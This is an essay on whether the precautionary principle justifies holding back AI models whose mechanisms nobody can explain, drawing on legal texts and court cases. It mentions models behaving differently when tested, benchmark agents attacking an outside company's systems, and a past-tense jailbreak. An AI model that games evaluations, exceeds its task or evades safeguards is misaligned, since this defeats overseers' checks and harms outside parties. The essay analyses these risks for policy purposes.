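# The precautionary principle and the release of AI models whose internal mechanisms cannot be verified

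## Releasing a model whose workings cannot be read

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a possible serious harm before scientists have established whether the harm is real. Lawmakers have written such rules mostly for the environment, chemicals and food. Each version has to specify how serious the harm must be, how much evidence is needed to suspect it, who has to prove what, and which measures are allowed.

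These rules are hard to apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A company can have a complete copy of such a model, test it for months, and still be unable to explain how it arrives at its answers. The question is whether that inability alone is a reason for precaution before release.

### How developers make a model they cannot explain

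Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, and anyone who can read the code can find the line responsible for a given result. Developers of a frontier model also write code, but that code only sets up and trains the model. The model itself is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next.

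Training adjusts those numbers. The network predicts the next word in a passage of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A second stage adjusts the weights again to reward responses that human raters prefer, or correct answers to mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check.

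Developers choose the network's layout, the training data and the scoring, but nobody has to decide how the model should do its work. Its method comes out of the adjustments that training makes to billions or trillions of weights. The developers can print any of these weights and run the model to see how it answers a question, but they cannot state the rules it follows. The same report attributes this to the way a model spreads information across many units at once, so researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for a particular behaviour and often cannot trace how an input led to an output.

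In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei contrasts AI models with ordinary software. If a food delivery app lets a customer leave a tip, somebody programmed it to. When a model summarises a financial document, its developers cannot say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He borrows a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built", much as a gardener supplies water, light and a trellis without deciding where each branch will go. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells frontier models, so he had no obvious commercial reason to admit this, although the essay also promotes a line of research in which Anthropic has invested. People outside the companies describe models the same way. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a news column from September 2026, Alex Mallen of the safety research group Redwood Research also speaks of growing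 a model, and the column compares the laboratories' tests to giving a person a task and watching what happens.

Behavioural testing judges a model by its outputs on chosen tasks and inputs. Internal verification would examine the model's internal mechanisms, the computations that produce those outputs, to establish whether the model has a given property. Interpretability research tries to explain those mechanisms in terms people can understand, but it cannot yet provide such verification for a whole frontier model.

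### Secrecy, complexity and unexplained mechanisms

People call AI models opaque for several reasons, which need different remedies. In 2016, Jenna Burrell separated three of them, which in plain words are secrecy, complexity and unexplained mechanisms. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, restates her scheme.

A model can be opaque in three ways. The first is secrecy, which ends if a court orders the company to hand over everything it has on the model, including weights, training data and test records. The second is complexity, which remains if the judge has the files but cannot follow them. Burrell calls this technical illiteracy, but *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that competence may not be enough, since a model can have too many connections for any expert to go through. Court-appointed experts with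 good tools and plenty of time would still make headway. They would meet the third kind of opacity when they asked the company's engineers why the model gave a certain answer and found that the engineers did not know either. Burrell traces this kind to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a vast number of dimensions and the scale on which people reason. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI and international politics, also argues that even someone with all the weights may be unable to find what caused a specific output.

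The case for precaution examined here rests on the lack of an explanation for how the model works. A legislature can end secrecy by requiring disclosure, and it can hire people to deal with complexity, but it cannot make a company disclose an explanation that nobody has.

Companies have a motive to blur the difference between what they cannot explain and what they choose not to disclose. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that those who choose an algorithm control how opaque it is, that explainable models often perform nearly as well as opaque ones, and that useful disclosure is often feasible even where an explanation is not. It concludes that nobody should take claims of technical opacity at face value. The first two points fit a lender or a public agency choosing a scoring formula, but they fit frontier models much less well, because no one has an explainable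 model of comparable ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that design and verification methods meant to give firmer assurance rarely compete on performance. The point about disclosure still applies to frontier models, since a company that cannot explain its model can still publish what it tested, how, and with what result.

### Four ways of putting a model to use

Release means making a model available outside the team that built it, and it takes several forms. Developers usually deploy a model internally first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it.

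| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developing organisation only | Restrict it, retrain it, switch it off | Yes |
| Limited access | Selected customers or testers | Monitor use, change filters, withdraw access | Yes |
| Public service | Anyone who signs up, through a website or a programming interface | Monitor use, change filters, withdraw access | Yes, as far as access goes |
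| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware | Ask hosting sites to remove the file; offer an update that users may ignore | No |

The important distinction is between offering a model as a public service and releasing its weights for download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a developer who controls the machines a model runs on can update its safety filters, cut off a user or shut the whole system down. The developer can do none of this once the weights are public. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which will stop many casual users, but this won't stop anyone who has already saved the file. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore call open release one-directional, since a company can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them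 back. Their statement has some credibility because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops open models itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after such a release.

A model can quickly pass the point after which its developer can no longer withdraw it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that the Chinese developer Moonshot opened its model Kimi K3 as a hosted service in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. Moonshot could have withdrawn the model during those eleven days. OpenAI took 264 days from announcing GPT-2 to publish its largest weights, whereas the weights of DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss came out on the day the models were announced. Most people can't run Kimi K3 for now even if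 they download it, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips. But hardware may get cheaper, and the downloaded copies will still exist.

Even with the reversible forms of release, the developer can only stop further use, not undo what has already happened. Other firms may have trained their own models on the outputs of a public service. This technique, called distillation, can spread a closed model's abilities without anyone seeing its weights. Thieves may also copy the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. Keeping a model in-house does not contain every effect either. Axios reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had set to solve a benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

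Some interpretability research needs direct access to the weights, as Tse and colleagues point out, and a hosted service does not provide it. Publishing the weights lets the most people investigate how the model works, but it is also the only form of release that nobody can undo.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Much of the argument about precaution depends on whether people face risk, uncertainty or ignorance. Everyday speech uses "risk" for all three, but a stricter usage, which economists usually trace to Frank Knight, reserves the word for cases where the odds are known. A bet on a die is a risk because each of the six outcomes has a one in six chance. Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are known but their odds are not. A new neighbour may turn out to be quiet or noisy, and nobody has a reliable figure for either before the move. Under ignorance, some of the possible outcomes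 are also unknown. People who buy an old house may worry about the roof and the wiring but never consider that a forgotten well under the kitchen floor could ruin them.

A frontier model involves all three. Testers can count how often a model complies with a fixed set of harmful requests. The resulting percentage is a risk in the strict sense for that set, but it holds for the public only if people ask in similar ways. Researchers have got past safety training merely by rephrasing a request in the past tense.

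In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, and released them with additional safeguards. This is a case of uncertainty, because the developers could name the outcome they feared. There is also ignorance, because models sometimes gain abilities in training that nobody predicted, and people cannot test for dangers they have not thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these cases and adds that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, while computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable assurances for AI.

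An engineer can estimate the odds that a bridge will hold a load it has never carried, because she knows how steel carries weight. Without a similar understanding of how a model works, testers can infer little from their results about how it will behave in conditions that differ from the tests. More testing is worthwhile because it covers more conditions, but public use involves too many for testers to cover in advance.

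Waiting for better evidence has its own dangers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. Measures adopted early on thin evidence, however, may be useless or harmful.

### A model that passes its tests

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model and has to decide whether to release it. Testers have asked the model for help with weapons in hundreds of ways, and it has refused each time. They have also placed it in simulated office jobs where it could have cheated without obvious consequences, and it did not cheat. The model has passed every test, but nobody can confirm from its internal mechanisms why it passed.

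At least two explanations fit the results. The model may have no tendency to do the things the testers were looking for, or it may have such a tendency but behave differently when the situation resembles a test. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, and the United Nations panel sees leading systems becoming better at producing misleading evaluation results. Amodei compares testing for deceit by outward behaviour to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, because you might learn something from the answer but would not rely on it. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, which may not carry over to ordinary use. None of it shows that this particular model is deceptive, but the company cannot rule out the second explanation.

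Two simple rules lead to opposite decisions on the same file. Under "release unless shown dangerous", the company releases the model because it finds no evidence of danger. Under "hold unless shown safe", it keeps the model back because it finds no evidence that excludes the second explanation. The company could reach either decision from the same view of the facts, because the rules differ on who loses when a point stays unsettled. Lawyers treat this as a matter of the burden of proof.

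The first rule may lead a company to release a dangerous model, which it cannot undo if it has published the weights, while the second may keep a sound model from people it would have helped. Both rules can be applied less bluntly. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a range from unrestricted deployment to none, with deployment under safeguards in between. The company in the example might offer limited access first and keep the ability to withdraw it while testing continues.

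The burden of the second rule, "hold unless shown safe", depends on how long the models' workings remain unexplained. Amodei would bet strongly that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. *Brokerage in the Black Box* treats opacity as a structural and enduring property of these systems. If Amodei is right, a company that waits for internal verification faces a delay of some years, which is already a long time in this field. If the opacity is permanent, the rule would amount to a ban on releasing any model made this way, at least where only internal verification counts as showing safety.

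## How the precautionary principle is worded

Some official texts on precaution come close to the rule "hold unless shown safe", but most require less. Several only bar a government from using scientific doubt as its reason for doing nothing. A legislature applying the principle to AI models would have to choose among these wordings, and its choice would greatly affect a company whose model nobody can explain.

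### From West German air law to the French constitution

The precautionary principle began to become law in West Germany in the 1970s, according to *The Judicial Development of the Precautionary Principle* (Preston, 2017). Clean-air legislation from early in that decade aimed to prevent harmful environmental effects, and by 1976 West German environmental law expressly contained a *Vorsorgeprinzip*. It called for early detection of dangers to health and the environment and, where appropriate, for action while scientists were still uncertain about them. The term is usually translated as "precautionary principle", although *The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a study for the European Parliament, gives "foresight principle" as an alternative.

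The idea entered international texts in the 1980s. In October 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted the *World Charter for Nature* (1982), a resolution on how people should treat the natural world, by 111 votes to one, with 18 abstentions. The United States voted against it. Bourguignon compares two later commitments by ministers from countries around the North Sea. In 1987 they accepted that they might have to limit the most dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. In 1990 they promised to act against substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things, even where no scientific evidence proved that emissions caused the damage. The 1990 commitment still required evidence that a substance had those three properties.

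The most influential wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development's *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Its main rival is the statement published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement came from a private meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators, which the American network convened in January 1998. It has no legal force, but philosophers and lawyers discuss it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats it and Principle 15 as the two standard examples.

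Two more texts followed within days of each other in early 2000. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity (2000) is a treaty on trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the Commission intends to use the principle in its decisions.

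France gave the principle the highest legal rank by placing it in its constitution, as Article 5 of a Charter for the Environment (*Loi constitutionnelle no 2005-205 du 1er mars 2005*, Journal officiel de la République française, 2005). Academic institutions and business organisations had objected most strongly. Godard, in *Le principe de précaution doit-il être interdit de Charte de l'environnement*, records their warnings that the article would block research and innovation and leave doctors, local officials and company managers legally exposed.

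### The harm, the knowledge, the measure and the command

Texts that state the precautionary principle are easier to compare in a table with separate columns for the harm, the state of knowledge, the measure and how strongly the measure is required.

| Text | Harm | State of knowledge | Measure | Force of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature, paragraph 11(b) | Significant risk to nature | The risk is likely, and people do not fully understand the possible adverse effects | Stop the activity | "Should not proceed", in a resolution without binding force |
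| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | No full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures to prevent the damage | Uncertainty is no excuse for postponement |
| Wingspread Statement | Any harm to human health or the environment | Science has not fully established some causes and effects | Precautionary measures, chosen after a look at all alternatives | Should act, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
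| Cartagena Protocol, Article 10(6) | Adverse effects on biological diversity, also considering human health | Too little knowledge about the extent of the effects | A decision on the import, up to a ban | May act |
| European Commission's Communication | Dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health, beyond the chosen level of protection | A known possible effect, but no sufficiently certain estimate of the risk | Anything from a research project to a ban | May act, or may decide not to |
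| French Charter for the Environment, Article 5 | Serious and irreversible damage to the environment | Uncertain whether the damage will occur | Risk assessment, with provisional and proportionate measures | Must act |

The Rio Declaration covers damage that is serious *or* irreversible, which includes poisoning a river that would recover in thirty years. The French article requires damage to be serious *and* irreversible. An AI company cannot reverse the publication of a model's weights, but that would not be enough under wording like the French article's, because the damage itself must be irreversible.

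Even a translation can change how much must be known about a harm before the rule applies. In the French text, which is the one the legislature adopted, Article 5 concerns damage that is "incertaine", or uncertain. The English version in the Constitutional Council's *Charter for the Environment* says "unpredictable". The French word fits uncertainty in the strict sense, where people can name the damage they fear. "Unpredictable" is closer to ignorance, since it might also cover harms that nobody has thought of, and the rule would then apply to AI much more widely.

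The principle allows a wide range of measures. The European Commission counts funding research and warning the public as precautionary measures, and it accepts that doing nothing may be the right response. It leaves that choice to politicians because scientists can estimate a risk but cannot settle how much of it a society should accept. Under the Cartagena Protocol, an importing country has 270 days to approve a shipment, ban it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Failing to respond does not count as consent. The protocol's provision on uncertainty lets the country decide despite gaps in the science, but does not require a particular decision.

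The Protocol also treats containment and release differently. Its advance agreement procedure applies to organisms intended for release into the environment, but exempts those bound for a closed facility that meets the importing country's standards. A similar line for AI would separate internal deployment from release, but it would be less secure, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed.

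### Effects that are "not fully understood"

The World Charter for Nature has the wording closest to the problem of unexplained models. Paragraph 11 sorts activities by risk. It rules out those likely to cause irreversible damage to nature. For those that may only disturb nature, it requires an assessment of the consequences and planning to keep the harm small. Activities "likely to pose a significant risk to nature" fall between these two groups. They require an exhaustive examination, their proponents must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

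In context, that clause applies only to activities that are already likely to pose a significant risk, though read alone it would stop every frontier model and many other new technologies. Someone therefore has to make a case for the risk first. When a model has passed all its tests, the dispute is over whether it is likely to pose a significant risk, and the lack of an explanation for its behaviour does not settle that.

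The World Charter's clause also concerns effects, which people can understand without understanding the mechanism behind them. Bakers knew what yeast did to dough long before anyone knew that yeast was alive. A regulator could likewise find a model's effects familiar enough to permit release even if nobody can explain how the model works. But bakers had centuries of experience with yeast under ordinary conditions, whereas a new model has had some months of tests, and testers cannot say how far their results extend without an account of its mechanism. Under the Charter's wording, missing knowledge of the mechanism therefore matters to the extent that it leaves the effects in doubt.

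A law on AI models could also follow the pattern of the North Sea promise of 1990, in which ministers committed to act, without proof of damage, on substances that were "persistent, toxic and liable to bioaccumulate". To follow that pattern closely, the law would have to pair "has internal mechanisms that nobody can verify" with a property that bears on harm, such as a dangerous level of ability. Toxicity is a capacity to do harm, and persistence makes the harm last, but opacity gives no reason to think that a model has a dangerous tendency, although it can hide one.

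### Stewart's four versions as rules for releasing a model

The texts differ in many details, so it helps to group them by type. The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished four versions of the principle, each with a counterpart for AI.

| Version | The rule for a possibly harmful activity | The same rule for releasing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty does not automatically rule out regulation | A regulator may restrict the release although nobody has proved the model dangerous |
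| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm | Release the model only if its dangerous abilities are well below the level at which testers have seen or expect harm |
| Best available technology | Require the best technology for reducing harm, unless the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk | Release the model only with the best available safeguards, unless the company shows that there is no appreciable risk |
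| Prohibition | Ban the activity, unless the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk | Do not release the model, unless the company shows that there is no appreciable risk |

Non-preclusion requires nothing of the company and only removes one of its defences. The regulator still has to find a reason to act, and there may not be one.

The European Commission describes how toxicologists apply a safety factor when they set an acceptable daily intake, with the size of the factor depending on how uncertain the data are. AI models have no single scale like dose on which to set such a margin, because they have many abilities that need not rise together. Tests may also fail to reveal what a model can do. A regulator could still require a wider gap between a model's measured abilities and the danger level when nobody can confirm the measurements by examining its internal mechanisms, but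 there would be little evidence for deciding how wide the gap should be.

The best available technology rule requires the least understanding of the model. An inspector can check whether a company has installed the strongest known filters and access limits without knowing how the model produces its answers. However, the best available safeguards may be poor. The rule also fits a hosted service much better than downloadable weights, because the developer's filters don't come with the weights.

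The effect of a prohibition depends almost entirely on what counts as showing that there is no appreciable risk. The same statutory wording could set a demanding test if the regulator accepts behavioural testing, or ban release for now if the regulator requires internal verification.

Stewart did not recommend the last two versions. In the abstract of *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* (2002), he calls the strong versions conceptually unsound and expects them to reduce social welfare. "Uncertainty as such does not justify regulatory precaution," he writes. He would have regulators consider instead how averse society is to large harms and how much they could learn before allowing a risky activity. This reasoning could support delaying the release of an AI model. Two more months of testing may be justified if they could reveal a serious danger, especially before a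 company publishes the weights. But if the company would be just as unsure after the testing, Stewart's argument from the value of information would not justify the delay.

### The weak and the strong form

Most of the debate uses a simpler division into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, uncertainty is not a reason for inaction. The strong form calls for action while the uncertainty lasts, often until the proponent has shown the activity to be safe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Rio on the weaker side and Wingspread on the stronger. Bourguignon distinguishes three readings. The minimal reading matches the weak form, the median reading holds that uncertainty justifies action, and the maximal reading holds that it makes legislation necessary until someone proves the absence of a hazard.

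These labels describe the command in a text fairly well but can mislead about the text as a whole. The French article uses "must", but it covers only grave and irreversible damage and calls for provisional measures. Wingspread's "should" sounds milder, but the statement covers harm of any size and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, so an industry might well prefer the French text. Legislators who call for a "strong" principle for AI convey little unless they also specify which harms it covers and what it obliges anyone to do.

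Critics call the weak form trivial because it only permits what sensible people already do, which is to act without certainty. People buy smoke detectors before they have a fire and fasten seat belts without proof of a coming crash. The weak form also does not settle any decision. A government that can no longer cite uncertainty as a reason not to act can still refuse because the measure would cost too much or would not work. The Rio Declaration allows such a refusal by requiring that measures be cost-effective.

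People who were sensible about their own homes have nevertheless often demanded conclusive proof when deciding about other people's health. Regulators long disregarded the danger of asbestos because no one had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Bourguignon cites other cases in which governments learned late despite early warnings, including passive smoking and leaded petrol, which stayed in use from the 1920s to the 1990s. A rule against demanding conclusive proof would have been useful in such disputes, even if it left open which measure to take. The critics are right that the weak form seldom determines what a government should do, but wrong to infer that it is useless, because arguments about regulation are often about whether the evidence is good enough to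 act at all.

A rule that regulators must prove a model dangerous from its internal mechanisms before restricting it would favor AI developers unusually strongly. No regulator could do this for a frontier model today, so developers would be safer from regulation the less anyone understood their models. The weak form of the precautionary principle is enough to prevent that, but it does not make the lack of understanding a case against release. That would require a stronger principle and a separate argument for it.

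Among other objections, critics say the strong form is incoherent because precautions carry risks of their own. Most of the official texts allow people to weigh costs against benefits, although a common complaint, made by the physicist Freeman Dyson in 2001, is that the principle forbids this. Rio calls for cost-effective measures, the European Commission calls for an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and not acting, and even the World Charter for Nature requires proponents to show that benefits outweigh potential damage. Dyson's complaint does fit the Charter's clause on effects that people do not fully understand, which makes no exception for an activity with great benefits.

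### Where the principle is binding law

The principle is binding in the European Union. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made it a basis of environmental policy, and Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union now includes it but does not define it. The courts widened it in the *Artegodan* judgment of 2002, which Bourguignon quotes. They called it a general principle of law that requires authorities to take appropriate measures against "specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment" and to put those interests before economic ones.

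The word "safety" in that definition could cover harms unrelated to pollution or food, such as an attack on a hospital's computers. The word "specific" narrows the definition, because merely stating that nobody can explain a model does not identify a risk. The duty falls on the Union's institutions, and on member states when they act within Union law, so a company does not breach it simply by releasing a model.

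The principle's legal force varies by country. The French government's leaflet *La Charte de l'environnement* says that public authorities must apply it. A report by the French National Assembly describes Article 5 of the charter as directly applicable, but exceptional and subject to three conditions. According to Bourguignon, Belgian and Dutch courts in 2015 recognised the principle only where a particular law included it. Many Australian statutes include it, often as an objective, though Preston notes that some require officials to take it into account.

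In international negotiations, the United States has preferred the word "approach" to "principle", and it subscribes to the Rio Declaration, which uses "approach". A principle of law can be a source of law, so a court may use it to overturn a decision, whereas an approach usually has no such force. But the word alone does not determine what a text requires. The Cartagena Protocol also refers to a "precautionary approach", and its Article 10 still gives importing countries a treaty right to decide under uncertainty.

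Lawyers disagree about whether the precautionary principle binds states that have not agreed to it in a treaty. It would bind them if it were international custom, a rule that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. In 2000 the European Commission declared that precaution had become a "full-fledged and general principle of international law". The Commission had a stake in that conclusion, since other countries could challenge European food rules at the World Trade Organization. In 2015 Bourguignon found that the question was still disputed. Some commentators considered the principle a non-binding political guideline and pointed to its weak position in trade law. Others thought that its adoption in the conventions on climate and biological diversity had made it general law.

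The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health does not contain the term "precautionary principle", but Article 5.7 lets a member adopt provisional measures where scientific evidence is insufficient. The member must then look for better information and review the measure within a reasonable time. The organisation's Appellate Body found that the article reflects the principle, and added that the principle may also be relevant outside it.

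The dispute over whether precaution is customary international law would matter if one country permitted the release of a model that another country feared. None of the treaties discussed here governs AI models, so the second country could not rely on their precautionary clauses and would have to show that precaution binds states generally. Even if it succeeded, the obligation would fall on the first country's government, and the developer would have to stop only if that government required it to.

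## How serious the harm and how strong the evidence must be

The Rio Declaration and the many national laws that copy it apply the precautionary principle when there is a threat of serious harm and some doubt about it. They don't define what counts as a threat or how much doubt there has to be, so judges have had to work this out. One of the fullest attempts came from a dispute over two phone antennas in a suburb of Sydney.

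### Two antennas on a club roof

The telecommunications company Telstra wanted to improve poor mobile coverage in Cheltenham by putting two antennas on the roof of the local recreation club. The club agreed, but some residents feared that the electromagnetic energy would make them ill. *Getting connected with the precautionary principle* (Bateman and Cashmere, 2006) recounts that officers of Hornsby Shire Council recommended approval, but the council refused. Telstra appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, which could decide the application afresh in the council's place.

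Telstra's experts and a court-appointed expert testified that the energy "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". The council relied mainly on non-expert residents, who argued that the court should apply the precautionary principle even if the antennas met every safety standard.

In *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council*, decided in March 2006, the court's Chief Judge, Brian Preston, held that the principle applies only when there is both a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage and scientific uncertainty about that damage. The authority may then take a proportionate precautionary measure, and the burden of proof on the question of damage shifts to the developer.

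Preston listed factors for judging each condition. To decide whether a threat is serious or irreversible, an authority considers how far the damage would spread, how large it would be, how long it would last and how its effects would interact. It also considers how much people value what is under threat, whether anyone could manage or reverse the damage and at what cost, and the level of public concern and the evidence behind it. The list contains no numbers, though some AI statutes now use figures to define serious harm. For the uncertainty condition, the authority considers the quality of the evidence of possible harm, the kind and amount of uncertainty that remains, and whether more research could reduce it at a reasonable cost and within a reasonable time.

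The antennas did not meet the threat condition. Their emissions complied with the public safety standard by a wide margin, and the residents had no scientific evidence of harm. Both conditions are necessary, so the degree of uncertainty did not matter. The court upheld the appeal and gave conditional consent, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's summary of the case (UNEP, 2006).

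Australian courts disagree about how likely the damage must be to count as a threat. A South Australian court took "threat" to mean likelihood or probability. The Supreme Court of Victoria held in 2010 that even an extremely unlikely danger can qualify, provided that it is not "far-fetched or fanciful". The choice would matter a great deal for AI, because most people consider many of the gravest scenarios improbable, but few experts would call them fanciful.

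Safeguards can also remove a threat before the uncertainty condition comes up. In a dispute over logging in Victoria, the courts found that, with measures in place to protect threatened animals, the logging posed no real threat of serious damage. An AI company could make the same argument about its filters and monitoring. That argument would be much weaker if the company planned to publish the model's weights.

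The comparison with the antennas is less favourable to AI companies than it seems. Telstra's measurements were well below a public standard, but there is no single scale on which to set such a standard for a model's dangerous abilities.

### Why nobody can have "full" certainty

The statutes that follow Rio refer to "a lack of full scientific certainty". Preston pointed out that this phrase cannot be taken literally, because nobody is ever completely certain about a threat to the environment. On a literal reading, every case would meet the uncertainty condition.

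He therefore required "considerable" scientific uncertainty where the threatened damage is serious or irreversible, and a court in Victoria later used the word "substantial". The uncertainty must also be scientific, such as a dispute between researchers over their data, rather than a neighbour's unsupported opinion.

The precautionary principle also does not apply when there is too little uncertainty. If scientists can establish the cause of the damage and calculate its probability, the authority should still act, but Preston calls that prevention rather than precaution. For example, a council does not need the precautionary principle to stop a factory from pouring a known poison into a river.

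A literal reading would support stopping the release of AI models because their developers lack full certainty about what the models will do, but it would equally support stopping the release of a new bicycle lock. In Preston's version, the uncertainty condition depends on what people are uncertain about and how uncertain they are. A frontier model would often meet this condition, given the limits of testing. But the fact that nobody can explain a model's workings satisfies only the uncertainty condition, and on Preston's reading somebody still has to show a threat.

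### Trading severity against evidence

The worse the possible damage, the weaker the evidence needed to apply the precautionary principle. In Preston's examples, a rule that covers only serious or irreversible damage can apply even when people are very unsure about the threat, whereas a rule that covers any "potential adverse effects" requires them to be much surer. His general explanation is hard to follow, because he writes that graver damage lowers the degree of uncertainty needed, but then pairs serious damage with high uncertainty.

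A simple calculation shows why this is sensible. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *H* its size and *C* the cost of a measure that would prevent it entirely. On average the measure pays for itself if

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *H*.

If a delay costs 10 million dollars and the possible harm is 1 billion dollars, the delay is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds one in a hundred. If the possible harm is 100 billion dollars, the probability need only exceed one in ten thousand. Preston says that probability and seriousness are assessed together, though he gives no such formula.

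The formula has two weaknesses, both serious for AI. It needs a value for *p*, which people don't have under uncertainty in the strict sense. It also sets no minimum probability. If the harm is the end of humanity, *H* is so large that almost any probability will justify almost any precaution, and somebody who wants to stop a project can always succeed by describing a worse disaster. Courts have dealt with this by requiring a minimum of evidence, however severe the possible harm.

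### The minimum of evidence

The leading European case is about antibiotics in pig and poultry feed. Farmers had for years added low doses to make the animals grow faster. Many scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, so that related medicines would stop working. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

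The evidence was mixed. In July 1998 the European Union's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin, an antibiotic feed additive, posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. The committee wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people before a full risk assessment. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as evidence of transfer, and the committee replied that it added nothing new. But the World Health Organization and other specialist bodies had recommended ending the use of such additives, at once or gradually, according to the court's press release, printed in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

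In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court upheld the ban. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that the judges did not require conclusive proof that the risk was real or that its effects would be serious, but they ruled out measures based on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The authority must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. It may then depart from its scientific advisers' opinion if it gives reasons of at least the same scientific standard.

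The Council's case was stronger because resistance is, in the court's words, "a virtually irreversible phenomenon". Pfizer argued that doctors could turn to newer antibiotics, and the court answered that the authorities could choose to preserve as many as possible. The Council banned another additive, bacitracin zinc, without asking the committee for an opinion. The court accepted that ban because there was already evidence about other antibiotics of the same class. A regulator could reason similarly about a new AI model that closely resembles an older model with known dangers in the features that produce them.

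In *Telstra*, Preston was making the decision himself, whereas the European judges in *Pfizer* asked only whether the Council had made an obvious error. Their judgment therefore shows what an authority may do on this much evidence, but does not oblige it to do the same next time.

The Belgian legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer has proposed that a threat must have "reasonable scientific plausibility", a standard between conjecture and proof that Preston adopted in *Telstra*. Repeated experience can meet this standard, and so can theory alone, if scientists have formulated the hypothesis rigorously and at least a minority of the scientific community supports it. The test therefore allows for dangers that have never occurred.

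A lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, alleged unlimited harm but was dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued several American agencies and CERN, the European organisation that built the machine. They alleged that its collisions might destroy the Earth in one of three ways, the best known being a microscopic black hole. They also relied on the European precautionary principle. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that this principle was not part of American law. She found that the American government's part in the project, which included paying less than a tenth of the construction cost, did not give her jurisdiction.

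In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the collider lawsuit. Plaintiffs in American federal courts must show a credible threat of injury, and the judges held that "speculative fear of future harm" is not enough. The size of the feared harm made no difference. They added that Wagner would have lost anyway, because the United States did not control the collider, and CERN, which did, was not properly before the court.

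Neither court ruled on the physics, so neither found the collider safe, and the appeal judgment is not a precedent. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, expresses sympathy for any judge who has to weigh such a claim, because the file is "replete with the infinite and the unknowable". However, CERN had physicists review the collider's safety, and they found no basis for concern about new particles or forms of matter.

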